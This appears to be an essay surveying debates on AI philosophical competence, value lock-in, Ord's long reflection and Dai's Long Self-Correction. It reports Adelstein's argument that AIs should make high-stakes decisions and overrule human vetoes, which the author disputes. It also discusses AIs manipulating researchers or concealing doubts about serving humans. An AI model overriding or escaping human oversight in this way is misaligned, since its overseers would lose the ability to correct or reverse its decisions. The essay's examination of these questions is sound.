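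Dai later reported that image generators had become much better at hands. That fits the comparison, since people could see that the hands were wrong. A commenter suspected that the landscapes had been just as wrong all along, but that people are less sensitive to mistakes in them. Mistakes in philosophy may be similarly hard to notice.

Another commenter argued that people should easily notice if their AIs were bad at philosophy, and wouldn't voluntarily give power to AIs they knew were incompetent, just as nobody would employ AI mathematicians that were bad at mathematics. The commenter accepted that philosophy might be hard to evaluate, but asked why this was more pressing than, say, the difficulty of evaluating economic policy.

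Dai answered that a society can probably recover from bad economic policies. He also described dangers that don't require anyone to knowingly hand over power. AIs could persuade people with bad philosophical arguments they don't know how to resist. If technology makes lock-in possible before people are wise enough to handle it, many might lock in their religion or ideology to show their loyalty.

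AIs that only seem to get better at philosophy could be more dangerous than obviously bad ones, because people would start to trust them. People already can't count on bad AI reasoning to look clumsy. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

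### AIs that can do philosophy but don't

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, asks in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) whether AIs will do philosophy of the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He expects superintelligent AIs to be capable of it, since they will be better than people at almost everything. He is more worried that they might not be disposed to do it, and might instead extend human concepts in some alien way.

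His main example is manipulation. An AI that can predict exactly how people will react to its words will constantly face choices that no human adviser has faced. It can't always ask people what counts as manipulation, because it may predict that they will give opposite answers depending on how it words the question.

Carlsmith is sympathetic to leaving much of philosophy for later, because people often get philosophical questions wrong and still get by. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to work on the subtler problems. But manipulation can't be left for later, because the AIs that help with this research will be in a position to manipulate the researchers.

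Carlsmith thinks philosophy may also be unusually hard to evaluate. Forecasters who can't wait to check a long-range prediction can practise on shorter ones, but nobody gets that kind of feedback in ethics. His suggestions include collecting examples of people applying a principle to a new case they actually face, and studying how AIs' ethical views change when they have time to reflect in a secure setting.

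In a comment, Dai replied that human feedback is slow, expensive and not safe against an AI that is superhumanly good at getting high ratings. He added that philosophers disagree so much that many of their methods and conclusions must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone or reproduce the whole range of traditions, and Dai found neither option acceptable. He later saw a narrow way out if the AIs realised that they were bad at philosophy and understood the implications, which could lead to a pause. He thought they would probably lack that insight by default too, but that it might be easier to teach.

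Dai has also argued that alignment training could make AIs worse at philosophy. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about it. On some plausible views, an AI shouldn't always do what humans want, for example because there might be an objective morality that conflicts with human wishes. A philosophically competent AI therefore couldn't be certain that serving humans is right.

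If developers reward AIs for being fully committed to human wishes, they may discourage the reasoning that leads to this doubt. An AI might come to deny that objective morality exists, because that view never conflicts with its training. It might say it is uncertain about ethics in general but not apply that uncertainty to its own values, or it might keep its doubts to itself. The argument depends on whether an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its behaviour, and Dai was unsure how much weight to put on it.

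One commenter replied that developers could divide the work among separate systems. One would do philosophical research with no stake in the answers, another would plan on behalf of people or institutions, and others would just follow instructions. The commenter wasn't sure whether this would remove the conflict Dai described.

Separating the research system from the planning system would remove the most direct problem, since the research system could question obedience without having to decide whether to obey. But if developers built both from the same trained model, the research system might inherit its blind spots. Someone would also still have to decide which of the research system's conclusions the planning system should use.

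### Tests of current models

There is a little evidence about how well models judge philosophical arguments. In an earlier project, from 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues produced a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. People who take only the closed box usually leave richer. Those who would take both boxes know this, but reply that the money is already in place, so taking the second box gets them an extra $1,000 either way.

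A test can check whether a model can identify what each decision theory recommends, but it can't mark the model's own choice right or wrong. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), decision theorists often don't say explicitly what it means for a theory to perform well. The paper proposes a measure of performance and a new theory that is optimal by that measure under certain assumptions.

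Surveys have a similar limitation. In Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take?*, the philosopher David Freeborn describes giving models a questionnaire written for professional philosophers. The answers show which views a model favours, but a model could match the experts just by copying them.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested whether models can tell good criticisms from bad ones. They reasoned that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still often agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good. They collected 951 criticisms of 442 positions in areas such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, and rated them by hand.

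One position in the dataset is that facts alone can imply a moral duty. In its example, Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A bad criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought", when that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. A good criticism is that the second premise contains the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three human raters gave the bad criticism 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

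The main score measures how often a model ranks two criticisms of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each error by the gap between the human ratings, so a lower score is better. Suppose a human rates three criticisms 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and a model swaps the top two. That is one error of size 0.3 in three comparisons, for a score of 0.1. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 0.080. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.146, and random guessing scored 0.173.

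So models became better judges as they became more capable in general. This somewhat supports another possibility Adelstein raises, that superintelligent AIs will be good at philosophy by default. Cooper and colleagues had considered that safety training might make models worse at questioning accepted ideas, but saw no sign of this in the ranking. However, they didn't ask the models to question their own values, which is where Dai expects alignment training to cause problems.

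They also compared models with and without extended "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Error without thinking | Error with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |

Thinking made little difference to the scores, and the changes are small compared with the uncertainty. The researchers' best guess was that companies train this ability mostly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical questions. If so, Shulman's plan is less likely to work, because it depends on methods from subjects where answers can be checked also working in subjects where they can't. But this is a guess, and the models are more than a year old.

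A model could also do well on the test by recognising the researchers' style, because the long criticisms they wrote themselves were almost always strong. The ranking measures agreement with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the criticisms, so a model that was better at philosophy than Cooper would lose points whenever it was right and she was wrong. Adelstein's ladder would face the same problem at its first step.

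Judging arguments is also the part of philosophy that Dai expected AIs to learn most easily. The *AI Philosophy Competition* tests whether they can produce good philosophy as well. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit essays produced mainly by AI, with reports on how they made them. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January.

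### The comparison with mathematics

Cooper and colleagues noted in 2025 that models were improving rapidly at mathematics and coding, where people can check the answers. AIs have since solved open problems in mathematics.

AIs have solved open problems in mathematics, which removes some reasons for pessimism about philosophy. Mathematicians, like philosophers, work mostly by thinking, and the AIs couldn't have copied the solutions from their training data. So AIs can come up with new ideas, which Dai thought would be hard for them to learn from examples of philosophy.

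In mathematics, an AI can make many attempts and keep the ones that pass a check, which it can't do in philosophy. Nobody could even count the solved problems in philosophy, because philosophers don't agree on which ones have been solved.

AI may still speed up the parts of philosophy that resemble mathematics. Cooper and colleagues give the example of voting. An AI might quickly work out whether a set of axioms for a voting rule is consistent, which is a mathematical question. But a proof that the axioms are consistent wouldn't settle which properties a voting rule ought to have.

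## How moral progress could continue before irreversible choices

As long as people can change course, they can act on their best guess about welfare and correct it later, even if neither they nor their AIs are very good at philosophy. But they need enough time to find their mistakes before someone makes them permanent.

### How lock-in could happen

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill gives reasons to doubt that values and institutions will always keep changing as they have in the past. Rulers have always died, and they have never been able to choose exactly what the next generation would believe or to build institutions that reliably followed their wishes after their deaths. Advanced AI could remove all of these limits.

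One of MacAskill's main examples comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Suppose a world government wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and designs every military and police robot to obey it too. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that nobody can destroy them all. The working copies might drift from the original as they learn, so the government sometimes reloads the original to check on them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution. Two rival countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify what the other's AIs would do.

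This kind of lock-in only works if the government can give an AGI a precise goal and be sure the AGI keeps it. So solving alignment, which Christiano wants to do first, would also make such lock-in possible.

Such a regime might not have to suppress anyone. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then fill a country with citizens who sincerely approve of the dictatorship. Moral progress could also end in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents could end it just by making sure their children share their morals.

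Early claims on space could also make the distribution of power permanent. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims it first can keep it indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour the most powerful groups at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

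Temporary power can become permanent. MacAskill describes a government that can hold on to power for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government lasts depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% in each period, the government has about a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years, but it will fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

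MacAskill thinks events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through mechanisms other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, and nobody has yet observed any of these mechanisms.

### Evidence from chatbots

Lock-in might also happen without anyone wanting it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied a feedback loop between language models and their users. Developers train a model on what people write, the model's answers influence people, and developers then train the next model on what those people write.

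The researchers first built a mathematical model in which a group of people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person gets a stream of noisy measurements and would eventually reach the right answer alone. But they also consult an AI, which combines their estimates into its own. They treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then incorporates their overconfidence into its own estimate.

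Suppose a group consists of one AI and N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting an opinion as much as one's own. The group converges on the truth if and only if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25. Confidence that passes from the people to the AI and back returns at a quarter of its original strength, then at a sixteenth, and soon fades. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so confidence returns four times as strong, then sixteen times. New measurements add up too slowly to outweigh this growth, so the errors in the earliest ones dominate permanently. The final answer might still be close to the truth if those early measurements had little noise. The model also assumes that people never realise the AI is repeating their own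 views to them.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing people who consult an expert. Another copy played the expert, which only summarized the group's beliefs. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and one was whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence, so real people might behave quite differently.

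Their real-world data came from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. They also checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as it should if training on users' views narrows those views further. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six results pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

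The researchers aren't certain what caused the drops. People may have written about a narrower range of things because they had learned what a chatbot is good for. The study also didn't test whether anyone's beliefs had become false or harder to change.

Losing variety of thought would still matter if moral progress depends on it. A commenter on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* attributed much of past progress to a large network of people with different blind spots pointing out one another's errors, and worried that a few AIs that think alike could come to dominate it.

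### Ord's long reflection and Dai's Long Self-Correction

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the long reflection in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about existential risk. In the comments under Dai's essay, Ord described the long reflection as continuing an untidy process in which philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have improved morality over thousands of years. Ideally, he would let that process continue for thousands more years. He has calculated that people could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

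Ord meant the reflection to happen before superintelligence. People would delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until they could be sure that the risk was low or unavoidable. They wouldn't have to ban all new technology in the meantime, and narrower tools such as theorem provers could help them think. Most of MacAskill's mechanisms depend on AGI or on technology that AGI would bring much sooner, so they would mostly be unavailable during the delay.

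Dai thinks the word "reflection" makes the problem sound too easy, as if people just needed more time to think. He proposed the Long Self-Correction in July 2026 because he believes humans are too flawed to build or oversee powerful AI safely. In his view, they have no workable moral framework, and they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy without realising how bad. They are also easy to manipulate, and can go badly wrong on their own by following a plausible philosophical argument.

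Another flaw on Dai's list is that morality works in practice as a kind of status game, a theme of his earlier post *Morality is Scary*. People gain status by showing the values their group admires, and most groups don't admire careful philosophy. Dai adds that power and status are a huge part of human motivation, yet people almost never reason about this openly when they discuss AI safety or altruism. One commenter warned against trying to correct this flaw, because a culture that gave its highest status to theorising might get little done, and many people might not be motivated to do anything without status.

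Ord saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing, although he wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful claim. They disagreed mainly about what has to come first. Ord wanted people to deal with the immediate risks of catastrophe before they settle down to think. Dai replied that humanity can't be secure until it has corrected most of its flaws, because the reflection could go off course and never recover, or people could end it early out of overconfidence. Ord expected such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also preferred not to give the reflection a formal structure, so he was less worried that a bad design would doom it from the start.

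Ord's answer is plausible for an ideology that spreads over generations. It is less convincing for overconfidence, because a government that thinks it already has the answers could build superintelligence quickly. But Dai's order would leave people exposed to other disasters while they spent centuries correcting themselves. They would probably have to correct themselves and guard against those disasters at the same time, and Ord accepted that removing every trap first was a simplification.

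Either plan needs countries to hold back together for a very long time. One commenter considered poor coordination the real bottleneck, since people need to coordinate before they can begin a long correction. Dai had left poor coordination off the main list, which covers flaws that seem hard to fix even with AI's help. Another commenter asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe. This is a fair question, because flawed people would be judging their own progress.

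### Handing the decisions to AIs

Adelstein distrusts human judgement about as much as Dai does, but wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, his pen name, 2026), he argues that practically every past society made terrible moral mistakes and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. People may be wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, for example. Later they could neglect digital minds, which might vastly outnumber them.

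He doesn't think AI advice would be enough, because people tend to ignore moral conclusions they find strange or inconvenient. People who decide eating meat is wrong rarely give it up. He compares a human veto over a wise, superintelligent AI to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

Adelstein guesses that a world run as a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world nobody steers would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If so, people who keep control but don't steer would get less than 1% of the possible value. Someone who thinks a world of contented people is already good enough would reject these figures.

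He would not hand over most decisions to AIs yet. They should first be aligned, skilled at philosophy, consistent in what they want and willing to change their minds for good reasons. They should also have proved themselves in less important jobs, such as running a company. As a compromise, people could keep the solar system and let the AIs decide what to do with the rest of space.

Adelstein suggested handing over power only if AIs from several companies agreed on the plan. A reader on Forethought's site objected that a conspiracy could manipulate them all, and that whoever controls the AIs could make them virtuous, wait until people gave them power, and then rewrite them. Adelstein's plan also needs AIs that are loyal enough for people to trust but independent enough to overrule them. Another reader asked why an AI aligned with human values would endorse a morality that contradicts those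 values.

Ideally, Adelstein would make an early handoff reversible by giving humans a legal way to take back control, such as a constitutional convention. He also argues that leaving humans in charge isn't obviously less risky, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. In Forethought's interview, he and Moorhouse discussed whether people should instead give up the option of taking control back.

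The two risks don't seem equal to me. People can give power to AIs later if they change their minds, but they can take it back from much more capable AIs only if the AIs cooperate. Reversibility also conflicts with Adelstein's reason for handing off. He wants AIs in charge so that they can do the right thing when people would refuse, but those are the cases where people would use the procedure to stop them. Humans still have a veto if the procedure works, and otherwise the outcome depends on the AIs being right. Taking back control also wouldn't recall any probes that the AIs had already launched.

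### Are there right answers to find?

The purpose of a long delay is less clear if morality and philosophy have no right answers. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and that people might be making it up from their assumptions and surroundings. Dai thought this was possible and wished more people were studying it.

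Another commenter argued that this would make the work more urgent. Capable AIs might find a correct method for themselves if there is one, but if there isn't, people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they delegate to smarter AIs.

Even if there are no moral facts, people can be wrong by their own standards, as the hedonium builders were. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* gave the example of a high-school student who is sure they want to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years, and hates the job within a month.

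Careful reflection could catch some of these mistakes, but it may not always lead to the same place. Someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy might end up with different values from someone who reads them in the reverse order, because what you learn first affects how you see the rest. One commenter therefore thought that even a process you endorse could fail to find your true values. Another commenter, who doesn't believe in objective moral truth, replied that your true values are whatever such a process leads to.

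They could disagree about this and still agree about hedonium. If a person could reflect carefully in a hundred different ways, and 98 of them led to rejecting hedonium, building it would very probably be an error by that person's own standards. If the hundred split evenly over how libertarian society should be, there might be no wrong answer. The first commenter similarly said that a good process should reject slavery, but that the exact level of libertarianism it arrives at might not matter.

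Path dependence is also a reason to avoid early lock-in. If careful reflection could lead to several acceptable futures, whoever makes the first irreversible choice picks one for everybody. Adelstein proposes that, if there are no moral facts, AIs should act like a parliament in which each moral view gets votes according to how many people would hold it after reflection. A reader doubted that anyone has the data for this, and complained that people keep wrongly explaining why the reader voted for Brexit. Even with perfect data, the number of votes for each view could depend on how people had reflected.

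### Will moral progress continue?

Ord and Dai both base their hopes on past moral progress, which Dai admits is mysterious. One commenter on Dai's essay explained it by saying that technology had changed people's incentives. Rich people have less use for slaves when machines do much of the work, and public figures behave better when millions of followers are watching. The commenter thought the treatment of animals showed how shallow the change was, since people condemn cruelty but still pay for it. If this is right, more time won't make people better unless the incentives also improve.

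Incentives probably explain part of the progress, but not why followers began to reward decency. The commenter also accepted that long-term vegans generally gain nothing from their choice. Even a partial role for incentives is a problem for a long delay after AGI, because governments and employers may treat people worse once they no longer need their work. This affects Ord's plan less because the reflection comes before superintelligence. The objection also supports Adelstein's argument that people rarely act on moral arguments that don't suit them, but his AIs would be trained by competing companies, which respond to incentives too.

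Another commenter suggested the more modest goal of keeping mistakes small and slow enough for people to survive and correct them. This wouldn't require people to become much wiser, but they would have to avoid building superintelligence or launching probes before they knew how to recover from a mistake.

### How much time is on offer

The slowdowns that AI companies propose are far shorter than Ord's reflection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days.

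Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Ord would ideally like more than a thousand years, which is about 2,900 times as long as 126 days.

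Amodei wants to provide time for safety work, not moral reflection. He also rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Critics consider the delays he proposes too short even for safety work. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

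People who care about the philosophical questions often postpone them too. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai asked why almost nobody else was working on metaphilosophy and described four people he knew who had thought about it. One expected the first aligned AI to gain enough of a lead for uploaded humans to settle the philosophy. Another had an idea that seemed sure to work but was too busy to publish it. A third kept the subject in the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it was important but was better suited to work on intent alignment.

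The commenter who had doubted that philosophy has a right method thought avoiding extinction and buying time were more urgent, because a few more years or decades would allow real progress on both philosophy and institutions. Dai replied that everyone dying isn't the worst thing that could happen. From a selfish perspective, he was a bit more scared of surviving into a dystopia run by a superintelligence aligned only in some narrow technical sense.
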